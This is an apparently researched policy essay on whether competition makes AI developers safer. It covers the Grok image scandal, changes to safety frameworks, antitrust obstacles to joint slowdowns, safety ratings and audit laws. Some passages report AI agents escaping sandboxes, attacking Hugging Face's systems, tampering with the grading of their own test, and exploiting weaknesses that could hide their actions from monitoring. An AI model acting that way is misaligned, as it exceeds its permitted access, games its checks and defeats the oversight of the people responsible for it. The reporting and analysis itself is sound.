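The stricter rules of xAI's rivals had the same limitation. Suppose that 1,000 people a day want to make such a picture and are split evenly among ten image services, nine of which refuse. If everyone they refuse gives up, the refusals prevent 900 pictures a day. But if four in five of those people go to the tenth service instead, it gains 720 users and makes 820 pictures, and the other nine services' refusals prevent only 180.

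### How customers and business partners reacted

Publicity about OpenAI's Pentagon deal helped principled users decide which app to delete. But people who wanted sexualised images also learned from the publicity about Grok where to get them. By January, anyone could see the results of Grok's poor safety on X, and that lack of safety attracted some customers.

App downloads are a poor measure of how customers reacted to the scandal. A rise could come from curiosity, support for Musk or demand for the feature itself, and people who used Grok inside X did not need to download its app. Vergnolle links to a March report in Le Monde that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. The suspicion is not proof, but it suggests that not everyone expected such a scandal to drive customers away.

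SpaceX bought xAI in February, while the episode was still in the news. Musk runs both companies, so the sale is weak evidence of how independent investors judged the damage. The Pentagon's decision is better evidence because it had other suppliers to choose from. By 1 May it had agreed to use xAI's models on classified systems, so it evidently did not regard the images as disqualifying. Advertisers and other businesses may have avoided xAI because of the images, but such decisions usually leave no public record, so the public deals probably understate the commercial cost.

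The company introduced its first restrictions 11 and 16 days after the feature appeared. Public outrage and governments contributed to them, and customers may have too, but nobody can separate the effects of the three with any confidence. The January rule blocked the pictures only where they were illegal, which suggests that the law mattered a good deal, since a company trying to win back disgusted customers would have little reason to limit the block that way.

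### Regulators and courts

Governments acted fastest when they cut off access. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok, and OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026), a machine-written entry in the organisation's register of AI incidents, reports that some bans ended after the company added safety measures. A ban deprives the company of every user in the country, including those who never made sexualised images, which a boycott by the minority of customers who cared could not have done.

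It takes much longer to establish that a company broke the law. Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations in January. The British regulator, Ofcom, said in October that it had gathered its evidence and would decide whether X had met its duties to protect people from illegal content. It has examined how X assessed the risk, how easily users can report illegal material and how X decides what to remove. If Ofcom thinks X failed, it must first publish a provisional view and let the company respond.

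During its investigation, Ofcom found that accounts without a verified age could still reach some pornography on X, and X changed its systems in response. The rest of the inquiry will focus on illegal content and complaints, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. On 3 December Vergnolle described that case as still open. She found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed assessed Grok. In one report, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". If a platform can choose which of its services to assess, its report may be thorough about the others but omit the dangerous one.

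Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026 under consumer protection law, arguing in part that the companies misled Grok's users about what it would block. Consumer protection law is an awkward fit because the people worst affected may never have been consumers of the product. Virginia wants the companies to give up any gains and pay a penalty for each wilful violation, so a victory would help the people in the photographs mainly by making the practice expensive. Jones alleges in the complaint that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, maintains that it tightened its protections promptly once it learned of the misuse, and says that explicit images of real people made without consent have no place in Grok.

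Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, has brought a case as a victim. The company rejects her claim, arguing that a plainly invented AI picture does not violate anyone's privacy, according to IBTimes UK. If a court agreed, victims would have a weaker claim whenever viewers knew the picture was fake, although much of the humiliation would remain.

### The European ban

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Earlier EU rules had mostly dealt with how such images spread. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for the human rights group AlgorithmWatch, supported the change because it would hold those who provide and deploy the systems responsible.

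A provider breaks the rule if it sells a system intended for making these images. A provider of a general image tool also breaks it if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the tool lacks adequate safeguards. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that a tool's ability to produce such images is not by itself a breach.

The regulation treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A careless company is therefore accountable for any gap between its precautions and the best available ones. The rules of xAI's rivals did little for the victims through market competition, but those rules help set the legal minimum under this test.

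For a closed service, adequate safeguards could include removing certain material from the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and watching for abuse. The regulation also suggests that providers who keep control of a system should follow up on misuse and give people a way to report it. William Fry thinks a provider that only forbids such images in its terms of use would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate.

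The publisher of an open image model can do the first two of these before release, but it cannot watch what people do with their own copies. The regulation partly allows for this. When someone gets round the safeguards, the publisher must take corrective action that is reasonable given how it released the model, and the text specifically mentions open-source releases. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann had wanted responsibility to pass to whoever removes the safeguards. The final test is consistent with this, since it depends on what a user can produce "without significant technical modification".

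A lot depends on what counts as a "significant" modification. A publisher can hardly count a separate filter as protection if a user can switch it off in a minute. Retraining the model on new images looks much more like a significant modification than switching off a filter does. Somebody who retrained the model and offered the result to others as a tool for undressing people would be providing a prohibited system of their own. The Commission has published draft guidelines and will take comments until 8 January 2027.

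Companies face fines of up to €35 million, or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher, as it is for any firm with a turnover above €500 million. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the first day of the ban, the Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep "nudification" apps off their services. Individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves.

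The ban would apparently have left out many of Grok's bikini pictures, because it does not apply to realistic pictures of partly undressed adults if the intimate parts are covered and no sexual activity is shown. The duties on people who use AI systems also do not bind private individuals acting for personal purposes, so most of the people who typed the requests are still a matter for national criminal law.

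### One company or a market pattern?

The episode may reflect xAI's own choices more than the effects of competition. If competition had been lowering every developer's standards to the same level, the other large companies should have been offering something similar. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann say in their AlgorithmWatch brief that most large general-purpose systems, including ChatGPT, already had safeguards against such images. Virginia likewise accuses xAI of omitting protections that other developers had adopted. Neither source is neutral, and the brief reports no tests of the rivals' safeguards.

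The Grok episode is poor evidence of a race to the bottom among developers of the leading chatbots. They have many customers who would be appalled by such a feature, and perhaps staff who would refuse to build it.

The objection is weaker once smaller sellers are included. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann describe apps that openly advertise their ability to sexualise pictures of real people, usually without checking consent, and face-swapping software that people can misuse in the same way. The EU cites the spread of these tools as a reason for its ban. Other firms were already meeting this demand before Grok had its editing feature. xAI added a mainstream social network where people could make the images and show them to everyone.

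Competition may well have kept most of the large developers respectable, which protects their customers and brands. It does not protect people whose photographs are online, because a stranger can alter those photographs with the least careful service they can find.

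## Safety promises under pressure from rivals

A large AI developer loses very little by refusing to undress strangers in photographs, but it could lose its place in the market by holding back a powerful new model until the safeguards are ready. A promise to hold such models back is therefore a harder test of whether competition rewards care. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023 and largely withdrew it in February 2026. That summer OpenAI lost control of some of its agents, and by September the heads of three leading AI companies were calling for the industry to slow down.

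### How a race to the top is supposed to work

Anthropic has made the best-known case that competition can improve safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a developer first has to stay competitive, because few companies copy one that is losing. He says it then has to show with its own products that it can adopt a safer practice without losing the race. Once it has done that, "the gravitational pull you exert is so great" that others have a reason to follow. He lists three sources of this pull: regulation, people's choices about where to work and, "even sometimes", the views of customers.

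He lists customers last, with a qualification. The argument depends mostly on the second step. A regulator can require a cheap safeguard of everyone, staff can ask why their own employer lacks it, and a rival loses little by adopting it. But if the safeguard is expensive, they are asking the rival to fall behind.

### What rivals copied

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was an early safety framework under which the company promised to have specified safeguards in place if a model reached a specified level of danger. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Some companies also added filters that, like Anthropic's, block requests connected with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since moved to require leading developers to publish such frameworks, and OpenAI has written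 a separate framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

Published rules for model behaviour may have spread in the same way. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* remarks that this echoes Anthropic's "constitution", the written principles that shape Claude. The resemblance is weaker evidence of copying, because OpenAI already had a Spec and, after the summer's events, had its own reasons to want models that understand the intention behind an instruction.

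Rivals do copy safety practices, and copying can turn one company's practice into law. But Anthropic does not credit customers with any of this in its own assessment of what worked.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepts that competition brings some improvements. Customers complain when a model is unreliable, and once one company finds a fix, the others need one too. But he objects that pressure to be safer does not ensure that nobody acts unsafely. Meta, for example, published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did.

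A developer that lags behind its rivals in fixing an ordinary fault mostly hurts its own customers, but the least careful developer may determine whether a catastrophe happens. Suppose ten developers could each build a dangerous model, and competition gives each of them, independently, a 90 per cent chance of adopting proper safeguards. The chance that all ten do so is only about 35 per cent. Adler therefore wants rules that raise the minimum standard as well as competition to improve the best safety practices.

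### Anthropic's promise to pause

Following a safety framework may be harder than publishing one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public promise not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. According to the original version, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its safety measures.

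Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic makes recommendations for the industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in some circumstances, but only for "highly capable" models. Its working test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

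| Situation | What Anthropic now commits to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
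| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor has such a model and weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The policy does not list the last situation, but none of its commitments cover it. Outsiders would most want a promise in that situation, because that is how a race to the bottom starts.

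Anthropic argues that if it stopped while careless developers carried on, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this has not happened yet. It says its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons came at a reasonable cost, but the stricter ones it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to put in place. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model's weights from the most capable governments was "currently not possible". By Anthropic's own account, then, the second step of the race to the top fails for some of the most important precautions against catastrophe.

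In exchange, outsiders get to see more. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and say so when it thinks the risk is significant. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the danger from other companies' models, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. In April, Anthropic also gave the trust power to approve the outside experts who review these reports.

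Williams and Freund of the research group GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy the most significant update to the policy so far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider every lab's safety promises worthless.

That last view goes too far. Anthropic announced the change openly, and a promise to stop while rivals continued might have achieved little. But a guarantee helps buyers identify a careful seller only if the seller must honour it even when doing so is expensive, and Anthropic rewrote its promise before it had to bear that expense. Customers do not seem to have minded, or perhaps noticed, since Claude's downloads rose sharply that week during the dispute with the Pentagon.

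### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

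Outsiders could easily check only the public announcement, since OpenAI would judge the other conditions itself. The promise to remain more protective sets a low standard if OpenAI measures its safeguards against the rival's. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 20 per cent of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 95 per cent. OpenAI could let its figure fall to 25 per cent and still be more protective than the rival.

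The condition about overall risk, which sounds stricter, is easiest to meet when a rival has been reckless, because anyone with bad intentions can already use the rival's model. This makes some sense, since a safeguard that only sends attackers to a rival's model protects few people and may annoy honest customers. The danger is that every company can reason this way in turn, and each small relaxation makes the next one look harmless.

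Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety promises now weaken if a competitor behaves badly. Anthropic's clauses concern whether it will wait, while OpenAI's clause would let it loosen existing safeguards. OpenAI's clause may not last, because the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the whole framework.

### The breach and the pauses

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems, and they also tried to tamper with the grading of their own test. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, calls this the first verifiable case of a major lab losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation.

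On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company attributed the changes partly to the Hugging Face breach and partly to the hacking ability of its next model, Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20 per cent extra computing power. A rival that skipped such monitoring could do the same work with about a sixth less computing power.

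By then Anthropic had found that its models had also broken into real systems during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, it said it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after repairs. During the pause, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had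 not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests.

Later disclosures support the decision to stop. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The company has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

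On 18 November OpenAI published its safeguards for each stage from training to release. It now trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

These pauses suggest that a lab will sometimes stop alone, since neither company waited for the other to agree. But they were short. OpenAI's two lasted 25 days in total, about a fifth of the four-month lead that Epoch AI estimates closed models have over open ones, and the first covered only part of its training. The pauses also followed accidents, after which any company would want to repair its own defences.

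Shelving a finished product is a more expensive kind of restraint, but OpenAI also had an ordinary commercial reason to shelve its model, because a model that ignores its limits could harm the customer who installs it. So the decision does not show what OpenAI would do with a model that was safe for its buyers and dangerous only to other people.

### Did customers or investors react?

The published figures show no commercial harm from the breach, though some are uncertain. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. On 29 September Axios put the figure near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Growth of about 75 per cent in under seven weeks would be extraordinary, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

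On the same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March. OpenAI was in its second pause at the time, and nobody had yet paid that price.

Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Anthropic disclosed its own breaches only on 30 July, so that figure is too early to reflect any reaction to them. Its record share listing in November is stronger evidence that neither the breaches nor the pauses that followed deterred investors.

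Company totals cannot show how fast either business would have grown without the incidents, and the rise in OpenAI's valuation also covers several months before the breach. Usage data are a little more direct. Businesses on Vercel's gateway took up the expensive GPT-6 Astra within days of its arrival in September, so they were evidently willing to pay more to a company whose agents had just attacked another business. Finding out whether more cautious customers left quietly would require comparing contract renewals before and after July.

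A weak reaction is unsurprising given the type of harm. The agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI's customers could keep working as before. Some customers may even have seen the attack as a sign of how capable the models were.

The clearest commercial penalties of the summer came from the American government. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials decided it had abilities like those that led to the export controls on Anthropic's models.

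### Why the labs asked to slow down together

On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They were not asking anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and two other Anthropic co-founders among the signatories. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and Willison later counted 1,324 names.

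Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why they turned to the government. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if neither did. The economic models of AI races describe much the same problem for a lab that slows down alone.

Amodei set out a plan in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay of 12 September, which Holland & Knight summarise. It has three stages:

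- Independent evaluators would work inside each leading company, with access much like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. A model that had reached a certain level of hacking ability, for example, might have to pass set safety tests before its developer could train it further. The companies might also limit computing power or the use of AI to improve AI.
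- Other governments, including undemocratic ones, would join, with inspections to verify that everyone complied.

Anthropic made its commitment to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match it, which is how a race to the top is supposed to work. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. But Amodei did not expect this kind of imitation to slow the pace of development. He wanted the companies to coordinate a slowdown with the government's help.

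If labs believed that customers would reward a slower and safer developer, one of them could slow down alone and gain its rivals' customers. Their request suggests that they expect slowing down alone to put them at a disadvantage. They could also share Adler's reason, which is that a lab that gained customers by slowing down would still be exposed to a disaster caused by one that had not. On either explanation, the people who run these companies do not trust consumer choice to set a safe pace.

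### What antitrust law allows

American competition law makes the second stage of Amodei's plan risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as a limit on output. An agreement to fund safety research together, with each company still choosing its own launch dates, would look very different to a court.

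A 1978 Supreme Court case involved a similar conflict between competition and safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers had stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The court rejected the argument. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the ruling may prevent the authorities from accepting less competition in return for more safety.

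Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on 21 September that a suit on behalf of paying subscribers accused the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The claim is unproven. If the suit succeeded, customers would legally count as victims of the slowdown, on the theory that they had paid for products that improved more slowly than they would have under competition.

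Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the labs did not need one to discuss safety, and that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. By October, some companies apparently wanted a broader exemption. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad one that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

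Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects statements from current and former heads of the two federal antitrust agencies, who mostly doubted that safety work needs an antitrust exemption. A 2014 policy already confirms that companies may share technical information about cyberattacks. The same reasoning could cover sharing a newly discovered way to make agents escape a sandbox, but it does not clearly cover an agreement about when to release a model.

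Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed an exemption, and many favoured official guidance instead. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. One expert preferred to regulate AI directly, arguing that the major developers had shown they lack the incentive to keep it safe. Regulation would also remove much of the legal difficulty, since companies that obey the same public limit do not need to agree on one among themselves.

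### Who gains from a slower race?

Many critics think the labs are asking for a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush newcomers while established companies could afford it. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption together should make everyone "deeply suspicious". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar complaint. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

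This suspicion makes economic sense. Suppose four labs each spend $10 billion a year on racing each other, and their efforts cancel out. If all four agree to spend only $6 billion, their market shares stay the same and each saves $4 billion, whether or not anybody is safer. Labs would therefore make this same request whether they wanted a cartel or a sincere safety agreement.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the companies police themselves. He notes that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it, had made a profit for two quarters, and had a share listing coming up.

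Closed American models are only months ahead of the best open-weight ones, many of which are Chinese, so Anthropic and OpenAI could lose their lead if only American developers slowed down. Amodei writes that the most effective method would be regulation of every leading American developer, including his own company. Anthropic's February policy says that such rules should spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

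The details of a rule would affect who gains from it, though none of this reveals anyone's motives. A public limit on the largest training runs would mainly hold back the leading developers. A licence that cost every developer $50 million would barely affect OpenAI but could put a startup out of business.

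## Ratings, audits, liability and insurance

Ratings, audits, liability and insurance leave decisions about safety with individual companies, whereas a joint slowdown would take some of those decisions away from them. All four measures aim to make safety affect ordinary purchases. Ratings and audits give buyers better information, while liability and insurance make careless companies pay more.

### How the Future of Life Institute grades developers

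The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes its *AI Safety Index* (2026) twice a year. It hopes that the index's grades will create "reputational pressure" on companies that competition rewards for cutting corners.

The July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in each area, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

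| Developer | Main way of releasing models | Overall grade (score) | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | Closed | C (2.28) | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Closed | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | Both | D+ (1.32) | D− | F |
| Z.ai | Open-weight | D− (0.88) | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Open-weight | D− (0.87) | C− | F |
| xAI | Closed | F (0.65) | F | F |
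| DeepSeek | Open-weight | F (0.47) | D− | F |
| Mistral | Open-weight | F (0.33) | F | F |

The four developers that mainly publish open weights average 0.64, against 2.32 for the three leading closed developers. Openness itself explains only part of this gap. One indicator measures how well a company protects its safeguards against further training, and a developer that publishes its weights can hardly do well on that. But the open developers lose many more points for missing documentation. For example, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have no published safety framework. And xAI, which is mostly closed, scores below two of the open developers.

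The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering may also raise a company's score, because it fills gaps in the evidence and the index counts engagement with the survey as a separate indicator.

A buyer who looks only at the overall grade could easily choose badly. Meta ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba overall but below both on current harms, which includes safety benchmarks and user privacy. Someone who wants a chatbot that won't mislead them should probably check the current harms grade first, although it also reflects military use of a company's models. The information-sharing grade depends partly on whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which many customers will have no view on.

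The index also grades companies rather than the models customers buy. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use. The index is still useful because it goes beyond what companies say about themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute, reassuring public statements by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their commercial conduct and lobbying.

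### Stanford's transparency scores

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover what went into a model, the model itself, and how people use it. Companies could submit their own reports, and the researchers compiled the information for six that did not.

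The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The average had been 58 in 2024, but the researchers had since changed many of the indicators and added new companies, so some of the fall may reflect a harder test. Some companies did disclose less than before. AI21 Labs, for instance, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy used for training, which it had reported in 2024.

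Developers of open models averaged about 50 points, compared with about 35 for developers of closed models. IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81, account for the whole difference. The other three open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, slightly below the closed developers. Publishing a model's weights earns only one of the 100 points.

A transparency score measures how much a company discloses, so a high score does not mean that its model is safe. A company that published alarming test results in full would earn more points than one that kept good results private. Anthropic leads the Future of Life Institute's ranking but belongs to a middle group that averages 36 on transparency. A buyer would have to decide which rating matters more, and few have time to learn how either works.

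### Do buyers act on ratings?

The most promising sign is that the top three companies for transparency, IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, all sell mainly to other businesses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four business-focused companies earned around five times as many points as the rest on indicators about how a model was built. Corporate customers often send suppliers long questionnaires before signing a contract, so their demands may well explain some of this. But the companies also lack a famous chatbot, and they may disclose more to get noticed.

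Companies react to being scored. In 2024 they gave the Stanford researchers new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The large developers then seem to have lost interest. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle in 2025, and Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. If the market rewarded transparency, they would have more incentive to improve their rank.

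Similarly, several of the models that American businesses adopted in 2026 came from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which have D and F grades. Cost probably mattered much more to those businesses than any index, and most of the adoption happened before the July grades came out. Nobody seems to have measured how a change in grade affects a developer's sales.

Ratings mainly help meet the condition that buyers can observe safety. They also make it slightly easier to hold a company to its promises, because raters check twice a year whether the company has weakened them. They do nothing about harm to people other than the buyer.

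### The restaurant test

For two decades, the favourite example of successful disclosure was the hygiene grade in the restaurant window. Los Angeles County introduced these grades in January 1998, after a television report on dirty kitchens. Inspectors scored each restaurant out of 100 and gave an A for 90 or more. The conditions for consumer choice were close to ideal, since diners see the grade at the door, bear the harm themselves, and can walk to another restaurant.

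Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the policy in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). They compared hospital admissions for food-related illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, before and after the change, and estimated that the grades reduced admissions by 20 per cent. Inspection scores also rose, and restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene.

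Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the illness result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They extended the hospital data and added records of illnesses that doctors must report by law. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before the grades began. Illness in Los Angeles would have fallen as the outbreak faded, with or without the grades. For instance, if a county normally has 100 admissions a year and an outbreak raises them to 125, the return to normal looks like a 20 per cent improvement.

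They also ran a placebo test, applying the original method to other southern California counties that had not changed their grading, and found the same improvement. This is strong evidence against the claim that grades made people healthier. The test doesn't show whether diners paid attention to the grades. The higher inspection scores could reflect cleaner kitchens, but inspectors can also raise an 89 to a 90 when a kitchen is no cleaner.

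AI ratings face harder conditions than restaurant grades did, because buyers don't see the rating at the moment of purchase, experts have far less experience of what makes a model dangerous than inspectors have of kitchens, and much of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. It is doubtful that letter grades in restaurant windows reduced illness, so a score on a website probably won't make AI much safer by itself.

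### The Illinois audit law

An auditor can see documents that a rating organisation cannot. Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The requirement begins in 2028 and applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

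Each of these companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has done so. The auditor must have access to the unredacted documents. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

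This addresses the condition that someone can hold the seller to its promise, but the company still writes the promise. If it makes a major change to its framework, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's permission. This law would have allowed Anthropic's February retreat from its promise to pause, provided that Anthropic explained the change and then followed the weaker version.

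The penalties are small for the largest developers. The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At $40 billion in annual revenue, OpenAI takes in $3 million in about 40 minutes. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act. A bad audit report might do more damage through publicity or a lost contract. Illinois also matters as a market. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate Illinois, California and New York together make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market.

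Amodei wants much stricter rules. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes a June essay in which he compares AI models to aeroplanes. He favours compulsory tests run by qualified outsiders, with the government able to block the release of a model that fails. A careless company could then not gain an advantage over a careful one simply by writing a less demanding framework.

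### California's auditors and the White House accord

California passed two laws in September 2026 that deal with auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to decide by 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization", a status that requires proven expertise in judging the risks of AI. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may conduct audits covered by the law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They must stay independent, so they cannot negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit.

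California's law explicitly does not require developers to hire one of its verification organisations (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), but it gives them a mild incentive to do so. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case.

The June draft contained an idea more useful to buyers, an "advanced safety standard" for systems that went substantially beyond the legal minimum. A careful developer could have used it to prove that it was better than its rivals, which is hard to do when everyone holds the same certificate. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) argued for this combination of a compulsory minimum and a market reward for exceeding it. The law that the governor signed does not include the standard.

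The immediate benefit for businesses is a clearer choice of auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that California had taken a first step towards more customers or laws requiring audits. A large buyer could speed this up by refusing to sign a contract without an audit.

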